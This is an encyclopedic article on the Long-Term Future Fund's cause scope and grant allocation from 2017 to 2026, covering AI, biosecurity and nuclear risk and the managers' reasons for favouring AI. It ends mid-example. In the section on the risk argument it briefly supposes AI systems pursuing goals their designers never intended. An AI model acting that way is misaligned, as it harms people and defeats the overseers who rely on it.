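# The Long-Term Future Fund's cause scope: AI safety, biosecurity and other risks

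## What the fund counted as "long-term future" work

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that pooled donations and granted them to people and organisations trying to improve the far future, mostly by lowering the risk of a worldwide disaster. It started in 2017 and had made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, when its managers announced its closure in August 2026. The LTFF was part of EA Funds, a donation platform that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) created for supporters of effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Vaughan (2017), in *EA Funds beta launch*, likened the platform to a set of mutual funds because a donor chose a broad cause, such as animal welfare or the far future, and a specialist chose the recipients.

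The early donors were mostly individuals. According to *Update on Effective Altruism Funds*, 403 people gave to the platform in its first months, and $118,342 of the money was for the long-term future. Open Philanthropy, a big grantmaking organisation that already worked on AI and pandemics, later became a much larger donor. It supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, as the managers disclosed in *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023).

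Most grants were small. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, counted 327 grants and $12.16 million paid out over sixteen months, or about $37,000 per grant. The average was almost the same over the next eleven months, when the fund paid $5.36 million to 141 grantees (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). A typical recipient was one person who wanted to spend some months on research or retraining. Grant sizes varied widely, though. In the round described in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), they ranged from $2,491 for writing a paper to $250,000 for a doctorate.

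Nick Beckstead, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, at first chose the grants alone. In 2018, partly in response to complaints from donors, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) replaced him with a team of five under Matt Fallshaw, a technology entrepreneur. Matt Wage became chair in 2019, as CEA's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019) records. Asya Bergal followed in 2021, and Caleb Parikh was running the fund by 2023. By design, most of the managers worked part-time and had other jobs in the fields they were funding. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh wrote that the fund had relied on the judgement of people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it wanted to support. Because the fund's remit was so loose, what counted as "long-term future" work depended heavily on their judgement.

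### Four concepts

The fund took its name and purpose from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* defends the strong version of this view, in which short-run effects do little more than break ties. Longtermism gives a reason for donating but doesn't by itself determine what kind of project to fund. Two donors might pay for the same vaccine research, one to help people alive today and the other to help people born in a thousand years, and only the second would be giving on longtermist grounds.

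A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would qualify even if the survivors rebuilt everything within a century. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The same pandemic would count only if it killed everybody or if civilisation never recovered. A trajectory change is a lasting improvement in how the future goes that does not come from preventing a catastrophe. One example would be a constitutional reform that made parliaments weigh the interests of people not yet born, if the habit lasted for centuries.

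The managers did not keep strictly to this vocabulary. A copy of their page from about 2023, which survives as Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund*, defines global catastrophic risks as those that could wipe humanity out or reduce civilisation "to a point where it could not recover". That is nearly the usual definition of existential risk, and it excludes a recoverable pandemic. Yet the page illustrates the danger with the bubonic plague and with smallpox in the Americas, from which humanity as a whole did recover. In the last version of the page, which Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, the words "existential risks" link to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on the subject. The managers seem to have had the narrower idea in mind and used the wider term for it.

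### The scope statements, 2017 to 2026

The fund had three names in its first two months. It was "Long-run future" in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017), "Far Future" at the launch on 27 February, and the Long-Term Future Fund by the time of Giving What We Can's *Introducing Effective Altruism Funds* (2017) in March. None of these announcements defined the limits of the subject. Donors were to choose the cause that mattered most and leave Beckstead to decide what served it. Vaughan did foresee that a manager might recommend something that didn't fit a fund's description, and left such cases to CEA's discretion.

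According to the fund's two-sentence description, as Beckstead quoted it in August 2018, the fund offered support to organisations working on "long-term outcomes for humanity", and grants would probably go to those reducing global catastrophic risks, "especially those relating to advanced artificial intelligence". AI is the only hazard the description names. Pandemics and nuclear war fall under global catastrophic risks, while a trajectory change could qualify only as work on long-term outcomes. The description does not separately list work the fund would merely welcome, and it does not mention individual researchers, who later became the fund's typical grantees.

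The 2018 team used broader language and was also more open about its leanings. In *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*, the managers said they would consider "any causes focused on improving the long term future", but expected to favour research into existential risks, especially work on making advanced AI "robust and beneficial". "Any causes" is the broadest phrase in the fund's history. Because the managers again named neither pandemics nor nuclear war, anything outside AI and existential risk research had to qualify under that phrase. When someone asked that December what it would take for them to fund work on a different catastrophe, one manager replied that they were open to it and that such grants would come, but that AI was the greater personal worry.

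By 2020 pandemics had become one of the fund's top priorities. In *Long-Term Future Fund* (2020), which opened a public question-and-answer session that December, the managers restated their mission as influencing "the long-term trajectory of civilization" through grants addressing global catastrophic risks, above all those from advanced AI and pandemics. They also aimed to promote longtermist ideas and do anything else that would make future generations more likely to flourish. That last aim is very broad, and it is the only part of the mission statement that clearly covers trajectory changes.

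The page's opening sentence names pandemics alongside AI, but lower down, at least in the copy from about 2023, pandemics are less prominent. There the managers described many of their grants as addressing AI or building longtermist infrastructure, and then welcomed applications on long-term institutional reform and on "other global catastrophic risks (e.g., pandemics or nuclear conflict)". Extreme climate change appears only near the bottom, in a passage for donors who doubt that AI is dangerous. The page does not mention asteroids or supervolcanoes.

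In the final version, in 2026, the managers kept AI and pandemics in the first line and still welcomed work on institutional reform and nuclear conflict, in almost the same words. They dropped the phrase about the trajectory of civilisation and changed the achievements they featured. The page of about 2023 had included forecasting platforms and a meeting on synthetic biology along with AI alignment projects. Of the five achievements on the 2026 page, four concerned AI and the other was a biorisk summit. Yet in early 2025 the managers had invited applications for work on existential risks or "humanity's long-term flourishing" in *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, without naming a specific hazard.

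### Three senses of "scope"

These texts are hard to compare with the grants because "scope" can mean what the fund was permitted to support, what it aimed to support, or what it usually supported.

The managers only recommended grants, and CEA approved them after checking each one for practical feasibility and against its charitable objectives (*Long-Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions*, 2019). The limits concerned the form of a grant at least as much as its subject, so a project could fit the fund's mission and still be difficult to fund. In late 2018 the fund could not pay out less than $10,000, which ruled out much work by individuals; that limit had gone by 2021. Grants to for-profit companies, or for work close to political advocacy, remained difficult to the end. Parikh wrote in the closing announcement that he had come to adapt what he would consider to CEA's "operational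 realities".

The fund's stated aim stayed broadly longtermist throughout, but its grantmaking was usually narrower. In August 2025 an applicant writing as FJehn asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether the fund still supported anything outside AI and biosecurity, having found no recent grant for any other global catastrophic risk (FJehn 2025, *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything besides AI*). Parikh replied that such grants were rare and that even biosecurity grants had recently become relatively rare. The fund did occasionally pay for forecasting, field-building and macrostrategy (research on the large questions that decide which long-term problems matter most). Parikh objected to ruling out everything beyond AI and biosecurity, because the fund did make a few such grants. FJehn then proposed that the website should warn people against applying for work on climate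 change, ecological collapse, asteroids, nuclear weapons and supervolcanoes.

Parikh and FJehn both had a point, because they were describing different things. Parikh described what the managers were willing to read, and FJehn described what an applicant could reasonably expect the fund to pay for. Only FJehn's description is of much use to someone deciding whether to spend a week on a nuclear-risk proposal.

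### Hard cases

Extreme climate change was within the fund's stated aim, since the managers listed it among the catastrophes they were open to addressing. Ordinary warming does great harm without obviously threatening the survival of civilisation, so a project on crop insurance or cheaper solar panels would not have clearly fit. A study of whether very high warming could cause an unrecoverable collapse would have fit, though the fund's usual practice made a grant for it unlikely.

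Forecasting is relevant to every risk. The managers argued that better predictions would improve decisions about the long-term future, and cited research by Philip Tetlock and others showing that good forecasting systems can beat seasoned experts. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) lists $65,000 for making Metaculus, a prediction platform, more useful to effective altruist and other organisations. Some forecasting grants were narrower, such as the $80,401 in the 2021 round for research on AI forecasting and strategy, which would have counted as AI work under any of the fund's descriptions.

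Rationality training is less directly connected to the long-term future. In 2021 the fund gave $15,000 to the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC). The managers' page allowed for training and helping to recruit people who work on existential risks, so a course in clear thinking could count if enough of its students went on to such work. It could also count under the clause about future generations flourishing, if better reasoning is good for the world in general. But that second justification would cover almost any good school. Someone could at least check the first by following what the students did next.

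The fund gave $16,000 to Wikiciv, the oddest of these projects. Its founder, in a notice reproduced in Scene Wiki's *Long Now Foundation*, called the crowdsourced wiki a guide to rebuilding civilisation after a global catastrophe. This fits the managers' own definition of a global catastrophic risk, which depended on whether civilisation could recover, though it would not fit a definition of the fund's work as preventing disasters, since Wikiciv makes no catastrophe less likely. If a manual for restarting industry worked, it would turn some existential catastrophes into merely global ones, whatever their cause. Whether survivors could reach and use a website affects the quality of the project, but not whether it was in scope.

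Digital sentience is the possibility that some future software will have experiences that matter morally. Even if research on it prevented no catastrophe in the ordinary sense, it might keep a prosperous civilisation from mistreating enormous numbers of minds, which makes it a candidate for trajectory change. The fund's page allowed for such work. The managers wrote of a future with many flourishing humans "(or other beings)", and acknowledged that some donors care most about reducing future suffering or reaching extremely good futures. But they said that most of their grants aimed to make it more likely that humanity has a future at all. *Launching the EAF Fund* introduced a separate option on the same platform for donors whose main concern was the quality of the future.

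When asked about such work, one LTFF manager thought the fund had supported some research on digital sentience before and hoped for more applications. Another justified funding it on the grounds that junior researchers who start on these topics fairly often move on to important work elsewhere in longtermism. On that argument, the grant is valuable because it trains a researcher, and the subject hardly matters. Rationality training falls within the fund's scope for the same reason.

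### The name

In the December 2020 question-and-answer session, a commenter suggested that "Global Catastrophic Risk Fund" would be a better name. The commenter argued that there are other ways to improve the long-term future than averting catastrophes, but the fund's opening sentence mentioned only catastrophes. The commenter added that a new name would avoid confusion with a long-term investment fund that Founders Pledge, another charity, was considering. Jonas Vollmer, who was then running EA Funds, disagreed. He replied that some grants, such as those for forecasting and long-term institutions, went beyond catastrophic risk, and he guessed that at least some of the managers were keen on trajectory changes. The commenter then proposed adding "predominantly" to the opening sentence. The fund declined because the next sentence, which began "In addition", already made that qualification.

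Vollmer was right about the exceptions. A few months later the fund gave $135,000 to the Legal Priorities Project for longtermist legal research, which fits the existing name better than the proposed one. But by the managers' own account of their approach, the commenter described most of the grants better. Donors could not have learned from either name how much of the money went to AI.

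## How the money was divided between AI, biosecurity, nuclear risk and the rest

The fund never published a regular breakdown of its grants by cause. When a commenter asked for one in 2023, a manager replied that they had no good figures yet and hoped to release some. EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants from all the platform's funds between 2017 and 2025, which readers can filter by fund, date, grantee and size, but not by cause. To work out each cause's share, a reader has to sort several hundred one-line descriptions by hand.

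Some of the grant descriptions are missing. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, announced that public reports had become optional, and 52 grantees who had received a total of $1.41 million opted out over the sixteen months to April 2023. Other grants fit two categories. Will Aldred, for example, received $40,250 in 2022 to study the risks from nuclear weapons and to train in AI strategy.

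Each grant counts toward one category, according to its stated purpose. AI includes research, governance, training and outreach. Biosecurity includes pandemics, pathogens and biological weapons. Work on nuclear risk counts as nuclear even if, like Aldred's, it had a second subject. Everything else, including research on digital sentience and grants with a vague purpose, is grouped as the remainder. Unless otherwise noted, shares are of the money in the published lists, and private grants are used only to work out how far off a share could be. Someone else applying these rules would probably classify a few grants differently, which could change the AI share by a few percentage points but would not change the ranking of the categories.

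### The 2020 tally

In the December 2020 question-and-answer session, a commenter quickly classified the fund's grants using a spreadsheet Vollmer had supplied. By that count, AI had received over half of all the money and about 19 times as much as pandemics, which had five grants worth $114,000. Forecasting had received 2.5 times as much as pandemics, and rationality training more than four times as much.

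Those multiples imply about $2.17 million for AI, $285,000 for forecasting and at least $456,000 for rationality training. The fund had granted $4.24 million by the end of 2020, so about 51% went to AI and less than 3% to pandemics. The remaining money, up to $1.2 million, went to areas such as career advice and general longtermist research. The rationality training figure is plausible because two grants to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, came to $324,021.

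The fund's grants that year also fit the commenter's result. The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) lists twelve grants worth $394,200, of which about 72% went to AI. The only pandemic grant, in the first year of COVID-19, was $30,000 for Gavin Taylor to study by computer whether tuned pulses of light could destroy viruses by making them vibrate. Bergal, who wrote up the grant, admitted having no good way to compare narrow biological projects with other things the fund might support. The Center for Election Science, which promotes a different voting method in American cities, received $50,000 in the same round.

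### May 2023 to March 2024, grant by grant

The payout report by Zhang and colleagues is the latest with a full list, though a few unclear entries affect its totals. The managers listed 129 awards totalling $4.99 million and withheld another 13 from the list, worth $529,819. Together these slightly exceed the $5.36 million the fund paid out. One $40,000 award seems to appear twice, and at least one grantee did not need the full amount.

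On a first pass, eight grants worth $165,962, or 3.1% of the money paid, went to biosecurity. One anonymous grantee received $127,000 of that for a year of policy and technical work. That grant and a $5,000 grant to someone setting up an organisation to research antiviral drugs date from April 2024, after the period had officially ended. The other six grants total $33,962. Half of that was a $17,000 top-up for a researcher looking for security weaknesses in new biotechnology, and the rest paid mostly for travel and conferences. Zhang thought the $17,000 grant might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant of the previous year, or at least among the top three.

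AI received about $4.41 million, or 88% of the listed money. Biosecurity received less than rationality work, which got $225,000 in three grants, and less than one anonymous platform for AI interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), which got $275,000. About $192,000 went to projects that were general, miscellaneous or too vaguely described to place. None of the listed grants was for nuclear risk.

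The biosecurity figure may be too low. Michael Parker received $40,000 for "Project support", with no further explanation. This was probably for biosecurity too, because the fund had paid Parker in 2022 to catalogue American rules on dangerous pathogens. Including it raises the total to about $206,000, or 3.8% of the money paid. The share would reach 14% if every private grant was also for biosecurity, but it was probably much closer to 4%. A biosecurity researcher may have good reason to keep dangerous details quiet, but a manager said in 2023 that requests of this kind were a small minority of the anonymous grants.

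### The other years

Biosecurity did best in 2021. In the round the Long-Term Future Fund reported that May, five of the 27 grants concerned pandemics, totalling $204,417, or 12% of the money. The largest was $100,000 for Po-Shen Loh's app to fight pandemics. The others supported Joel Becker's research on forecasting and pandemics ($42,000), Sam Chorlton's work on making genetic sequencing data easier to analyse ($37,500), a doctorate on modelling viral pandemics ($18,000) and a research assistant for a project on the lessons of COVID-19 ($6,917). The managers expected to get Loh's $100,000 back, along with up to $120,000 from an AI grant. Excluding both sums, the pandemic share falls to about 7%.

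The round came a few months after the argument over the commenter's tally, so the managers may have been responding to it. COVID-19 seems at least as likely a cause, since it would have led to more proposals of this kind even without that argument. The round also accounts for only about a third of the money paid in 2021. Its closest thing to a nuclear grant was $70,000 to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for work on global security, forecasting and public communication.

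The next report, by Bergal and colleagues, covers January 2022 to April 2023 and lists many more grants. Fourteen were for biosecurity, worth about $273,000, or 3% of the listed money. Jade Zaslavsky received $85,000 to build machine-learning models that detect genetic engineering in pathogens. This grant could arguably count as AI, but its purpose was biosecurity. Most of the others were much smaller, such as $27,800 for Theo Knopfer to explore European biosecurity policy and $20,000 towards Noga Aharony's doctorate on detecting new pathogens. Two further grants, worth $13,800 together, may also count as biosecurity. Over the same period, two projects on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, received at least $271,000, about as much as all fourteen biosecurity grants combined.

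The identifiable nuclear grants also fall here. They are Aldred's stipend and $5,000 for Isabel Johnson to research and write a book on the unknown dangers of a modern nuclear strike. Together they total $45,250, under half a percent of the listed money, and part of that paid for training in AI strategy.

Subtracting earlier payouts from the fund's lifetime total of just under $35 million leaves roughly $8.5 million granted after April 2024, about a quarter of the total. No payout report breaks this amount down by cause. FJehn's exchange with Parikh suggests that little of it went to causes other than AI and biosecurity, at least until August 2025. The only figures for 2026 concern the money left when the fund closed. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, about $0.9 million was to go to the new AI fund and about $2.8 million to existing applicants and longtermist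 projects. Parikh expected most of the money to support work on shaping advanced AI.

### Was there a drift toward AI?

AI already received most of the money in the fund's first large round, in July 2018, when Beckstead was choosing the grants alone. The fund gave $488,994 of $917,002 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment. The rest went to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, the Center for Applied Rationality and a research project called Forethought. Parikh wrote in the closing announcement that the fund had become mostly focused on AI risk "over the last few years", which is right about the direction but makes the change sound more recent than it was.

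| Period | Money classified | AI | Biosecurity | Nuclear | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | $1.03 million | 55% | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| 2017–2020 (commenter's tally) | $4.24 million | 51% | 3% | not counted | 46% |
| Round reported in May 2021 | $1.65 million | 62% | 12% | 0% | 25% |
| January 2022–April 2023 | $10.03 million | 78% | 3% | 0.5% | 19% |
| May 2023–April 2024 | $4.99 million | 88% | 3% | 0% | 8% |

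AI's share of the money grew from a little over half to nearly nine tenths, while the share for rationality, forecasting, general longtermist research and community projects shrank. Biosecurity can't have lost much, because its share was always small except in 2021. From the commenter's tally onwards, these lists contain 32 biosecurity grants worth about $758,000, or 3.6% of the money.

The pattern is slightly different in dollars because the fund had less to spend after 2022. Between the last two periods, AI grants fell from about $490,000 a month to $367,000. Biosecurity grants fell from $17,000 a month to $14,000, or stayed level if Parker's second grant counts. Grants for everything else fell 70%, from about $117,000 a month to $35,000. Part of that fall is due to two large grants in early 2022, $250,000 for an anonymous conference and $200,000 for the prediction market Manifold, but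 it would still be large without them.

"Displaced" overstates AI's effect on the other causes, since AI funding was also falling. The managers had raised their standard for funding at the end of 2022. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier that year. A likely explanation is that general projects more often fell just below the new standard. The grant lists can't confirm this because they show only what the managers accepted, and they would look the same if people had stopped applying with such projects.

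### Technical safety and governance

The AI money was split even more unevenly between governance and other work than the fund's money was between AI and other causes. In the 2023–24 list, eleven grants were clearly for AI governance, totaling about $205,000. They include $50,000 for Kristy Loke's research on AI development and safety engagement, $32,653 for Morgan Simpson to write policy papers and $8,000 for an anonymous study of export restrictions on AI chips. Adding the doubtful cases raises the total to about $366,000. The largest of those cases is a $98,000 grant to Palisade Research, which planned to show policymakers what AI systems could do in a cyberattack. The rest of the AI money, more than $4 million and at least eleven times the higher governance total, went mainly to technical research and to training people for it, with some for outreach such as Robert Miles's videos on AI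 safety.

Governance received more on the earlier list, about $717,000 over sixteen months. More than half of that was one grant of $401,537 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, the largest grant on the list. The other governance grants came to about $20,000 a month, close to the $17,000 a month of the following year.

A reader of the 2024 report by Zhang and colleagues asked in the comments why it included so little policy work. According to the reply, the fund didn't receive many applications in the area, which wasn't clearly bad. Policy had many excellent organisations that could take on junior people, while the technical side had only a handful, so a newcomer to policy was often better off with a job than with a grant for independent work. The reply also said that the effective altruism label made policy grants difficult to publicise, and that many grants which helped to build the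 policy field weren't described as doing so. According to the same reply, the managers were keen on such work and often tried to refer proposals to other funders.

The first two reasons would explain a small share, while the point about the label suggests that the share was larger than it looked. But even if all the private money in that period and all the doubtful cases went to governance, governance would have received only about 17% of what the fund paid. Unlabelled field-building could add to that, but probably not enough to close the gap with technical work. It is impossible to check whether governance applications were really so few, because the managers published the number of applications but not their subjects.

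### Other funders

The commenter who made the 2020 tally also compared the fund with Open Philanthropy, which had spent about $1.50 on AI for every dollar it spent on biosecurity, while the LTFF had spent about $19. The LTFF's ratio fell to 5 to 1 in the May 2021 round, then rose to about 29 to 1 in the next list and 27 to 1 in the last. Some of the difference between the two funders comes from the kinds of grants they made. Open Philanthropy could support large institutions such as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which were unlikely to apply to a fund that mostly made small grants to individuals. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the LTFF did fund small biosecurity projects in 2021.

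The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also backs work on catastrophic risks, is a closer match. An analyst assigned each of the 89 organisations it recommended in 2025 to one or two causes, then took the midpoint between the lowest and highest plausible totals for each cause. Of about $34.2 million, AI received roughly $29.4 million (86%) and biosecurity $2.6 million (7.5%). Other global catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, received about $161,000 (less than 0.5%). The AI share is almost the same as the LTFF's in 2023–24, while the biosecurity share is about twice as large. The analyst, who had not counted earlier years as carefully, had the impression that the fund used to spread its money more widely and moved towards AI as the technology advanced.

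## The reasons given for favouring AI, and the objections

The managers never published a single full defence of this balance. In answers to donors and applicants between 2020 and 2024, they gave four reasons for it: AI was the most pressing risk, few good applications arrived from other fields, the managers knew AI best, and other funders neglected small AI safety projects. The first reason implies that the managers should have favoured AI even when a pandemic project looked equally promising, while the second could explain the balance without any preference for AI.

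### The size of the risk

In the December 2020 session, the commenter who had tallied the grants asked what the main arguments for focusing on AI were and who had decided on that focus. Vollmer replied that the fund prioritised AI roughly for reasons others in effective altruism had explained at length, for instance in Open Philanthropy's report, and because of the fund's comparative advantage.

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, made that organisation's case most fully in 2016. He argued that AI might soon change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and put the chance of this within twenty years at 10% or more. The change could be catastrophic if people misused powerful systems, or if the systems pursued goals their designers never intended. Since very few people were working on the problem, an additional donor could achieve a lot.

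The commenter replied that this explained why AI was a priority, but that hardly anyone had explained why it should come before biosecurity. Open Philanthropy believed its own argument but still divided its money between the two far more evenly than the LTFF did. Vollmer agreed with many of the commenter's points, but had no time to continue the discussion and could not share everything.

*The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord published earlier that year, did compare the risks directly. It put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in ten from AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in a thousand from nuclear war. Anyone who accepts these guesses has a fair reason to spend little on nuclear risk. But by the same guesses, AI is only about three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, and the fund had given it 19 times as much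 money.

That mismatch doesn't prove the fund was wrong. A donor should care about what the next dollar achieves, which also depends on how much others are spending and how easily money reduces the risk. A fund much smaller than Open Philanthropy could reasonably put everything into the area where it expected the next dollar to do slightly more good, because its grants would barely use up the best opportunities there. But this defence requires the managers to have believed that area was AI, and in 2020 at least one of them did not.

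They were more explicit three years later, in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* by Linch, calebp and colleagues (2023). (Linch and calebp are the forum names of Zhang and Parikh.) Daniel Eth, a fund manager, put the chance of AI causing doom at around 30%. Eth thought the fund had made too many biosecurity grants, and tended to score such applications lower than the other managers did. Parikh replied that most of those grants were made when money was plentiful, and that the fund should probably still support outstanding biosecurity work. Zhang guessed that everyone at the fund considered AI the more likely source of existential catastrophe, and noted that nobody had objected to a recent decision to reserve almost all of its limited money for alignment.

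That decision shows a preference for AI, at least when money was short. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like* (2023) describes invented but typical grants that managers might make at different budgets. One of the three examples for a budget of only $100,000 over six months is $4,000 for an expert to spend three weeks with a biosecurity research organisation. According to a footnote, some managers and advisers would oppose any biosecurity grant at that budget.

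The managers were more open about their views on some other causes. In 2020 one of them was unenthusiastic about climate change because it seemed unlikely to threaten humanity's existence and already attracted a lot of money. Another, asked how to spend a billion dollars, suggested giving something like $10–20 million to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a large nuclear security organisation, as an example of robustly good work that would not normally be exciting.

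### The applications

Vollmer's other explanation was that few people applied with pandemic projects. He thought that mentioning pandemics less prominently on the fund's page might be more honest with donors but could further reduce the number of such applications.

In the same session, Adam Gleave, an AI researcher who was one of the managers, said that at the margin he was "about equally excited" by biosecurity and AI, largely because longtermists had neglected biosecurity much more. In recent rounds the fund had received substantially more applications for AI than for biosecurity. It had still received a reasonable number for biosecurity, but had accepted relatively few of those. Many applicants wanted to raise general awareness. Gleave thought the success of such projects depended on choosing the right audience and knowing the field well enough to judge what that audience needed to hear.

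Gleave adds to Vollmer's account that the managers had biosecurity proposals to choose from and rejected most of them. They may have been right to, since a careless project in this field can spread dangerous information. One manager estimated that worry about serious harm affected fewer than 10% of the fund's decisions, but a higher proportion in biosecurity, policy and community building.

The commenter objected that waiting for applications was a poor way to find biosecurity projects, because relatively few effective altruists worked in the field. The alternative was active grantmaking, in which managers seek out or commission projects. One manager agreed that the applicant pool limited the fund and wanted to publish project ideas or approach people directly, but said the managers lacked the time.

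The managers did lack time, and the shortage got worse. *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023) records 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023. Oliver Habryka, another manager, estimated that the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff handled them, or roughly three hours per application. In the September 2023 session Lawrence Chan, who had just joined, said the fund did little or nothing to actively solicit applications. But the managers also chose which fields to develop in the time they had. By the end of 2024 Parikh was working on information security for catastrophic risks. Zhang hoped to expand that work and to seek out projects on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. Neither effort was likely to bring in many proposals on pandemics or nuclear war.

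The pool also depended on where people heard about the fund. For the September 2023 session, Parikh looked through about 200 recent applications and estimated that 50–60% of the applicants had come through the effective altruism community. Another 10–15% had come through training programmes, and both of those he named were about AI. One was MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. According to Zhang, by late 2024 more than two thirds of a typical MATS intake applied to the fund. No biosecurity programme seems to have supplied applicants on that scale.

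The fund's past grants probably discouraged people working outside AI from applying. In 2020 one manager urged readers not to be put off if the fund had never supported projects in their area. But the grant list in 2024 was almost all AI, and people in other fields could reasonably have been put off anyway.

In the August 2025 exchange with Parikh, FJehn wrote that a lack of applications didn't seem to explain why there were no grants for other risks, because FJehn had applied with such projects and knew several others who had. FJehn asked for an example of a project of this kind that the fund would support. Parikh said the fund would keep considering a range of areas and choosing whatever seemed most promising, but gave no example.

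FJehn's evidence shows that there were such applications, but it can't establish that the managers treated them unfairly. Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund accepted 19% of all applications in 2023–24. At that rate, five applicants of average quality would all have been rejected about a third of the time, and ten applicants about 12% of the time. A run of rejections over several years would be harder to attribute to chance, but nobody outside the fund knows how many people applied.

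Parikh could have settled much of this by checking whether the applications were distributed very differently from the grants. He offered to do so the following week, and FJehn asked to hear the result, but he didn't post one in the thread, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere before the fund closed a year later. Earlier, the manager who had no breakdown by cause to offer readers of *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* also hadn't known what fraction of applications outside AI and biosecurity succeeded.

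### What the managers knew

Vollmer didn't explain what he meant by the fund's comparative advantage, but he was probably referring to its managers' expertise. In another answer in the 2020 session, one manager said they especially liked grants in areas where someone on the team was already an expert. That is sensible because a manager who can't tell a promising biology proposal from a bad one may waste money or fund something dangerous. The team's expertise was mostly in AI. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the managers' main work at the end included technical AI safety research and AI policy.

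The anonymous $17,000 biotechnology grant was for a proposal outside that expertise. The applicant first asked for a year's stipend, then found other funding for most of that period and asked for the difference. Zhang, the main evaluator, asked an academic in the field for frank feedback, then checked the academic's reasoning with a biosecurity researcher outside academia. Both advisers liked the approach and thought the applicant was suited to it. Zhang approved of the applicant's ability to work discreetly, which is harder for academics who have to publish, but saw a real risk of harm. Zhang was also uncomfortable relying so heavily on the advisers when deciding whether to go ahead.

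So the managers could fund biosecurity without being experts in it, though it took more work. Consulting two outsiders on a $17,000 application took a lot of time for a fund that could spend only about three hours on an average one. AI grants sometimes raised the same difficulty. In the same payout report, Zhang admitted lacking the technical knowledge to settle a dispute about how the interpretability research the fund had supported compared with similar work at the AI company Anthropic. But Zhang had several colleagues who worked on AI safety and could help with such questions.

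Expertise is a much less convincing reason for nine years of emphasis on AI, because the fund could choose its managers. In 2020 the commenter asked why the managers' skills were so heavily tilted toward AI if pandemics were to have equal standing, and got no direct answer. When the fund was looking for a new chair in 2023, Zhang said that a deep understanding of AI alignment should count for more than knowledge of biosecurity or nuclear security, because the fund made more grants in alignment than in other technical fields. That was a reasonable way to fill one important post, but if the fund keeps hiring people to match its past grants, its managers will keep finding AI proposals the easiest to judge.

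The managers had a reason not to hire a specialist for every field. One of them said in 2020 that the team stayed small mainly because of the work of coordinating more people. But one part-time biosecurity specialist would have been a modest addition, and could have both assessed and advised applicants.

### Gaps left by other funders

In *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, the Long-Term Future Fund's December 2024 appeal for donations, Zhang argued that no other funder specialised in technical AI safety work aimed at global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants were usually in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars or the low millions, too large for someone who needed six months' salary. Schmidt Futures, another philanthropic organisation, had a new AI safety programme that excluded research into catastrophic risks. Programmes from the British government's AI Safety Institute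 and from OpenAI tended to be short-lived or to have large minimum grants. Manifund let people post projects for donors to consider, but couldn't guarantee that any donor would read them, and it required applicants to make everything public.

Zhang also supported small projects of this kind because a fund that paid independent researchers could give a few more people the freedom to disagree with AI companies. Those companies paid for a large part of technical safety research, and people who worked for them, or hoped to, might hesitate to criticise them.

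The argument is strong but incomplete. People with inside knowledge of Open Philanthropy supported part of it. Bergal, who worked there as well as chairing the LTFF, said in September 2023 that Open Philanthropy had one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants and no open applications for direct technical safety research. But Zhang's list of funders omitted the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave most of its money to AI, and some European funders that Zhang knew less about.

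Zhang didn't make the same comparison for biosecurity or nuclear risk, though much of the argument would apply to them too. A manager said in 2020 that Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000, which would also be an obstacle to a biologist who needed $20,000. But Zhang guessed in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had two to five people making biosecurity grants and only one or two working on alignment. The researcher who received the $17,000 had also found other money for most of the year, so at least one person could get support elsewhere for unusual biosecurity work. This is too little evidence to show whether the gap in biosecurity was smaller.

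Nuclear risk may have had the clearest funding gap. The MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the largest private funders of nuclear security, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Zhang wrote that a well-funded LTFF could step in when other funders left an area for reasons unrelated to its expected impact. The fund doesn't seem to have done this for nuclear risk, even though its page still welcomed such proposals. The managers may have judged that the available projects would do too little to reduce the chance of extinction, but their choice would then rest on the size of the risk rather than on the gap left by other funders.

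### How one bar could produce the same grants

The managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and approved it if the average score passed a threshold, which was 2.9 in August 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund didn't mention separate thresholds for different causes when it described this one, although a manager had said in 2020 that they might apply a different bar to different areas. The same manager had seen scores vary more within causes than between them, and so hadn't thought very deeply about which cause mattered most.

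Suppose two funds each receive 400 applications a year and make 80 grants of equal size. Fund A gets mostly AI proposals and accepts one in five proposals from every field. Fund B gets three times as many biosecurity proposals as Fund A but accepts only one in fifteen of them.

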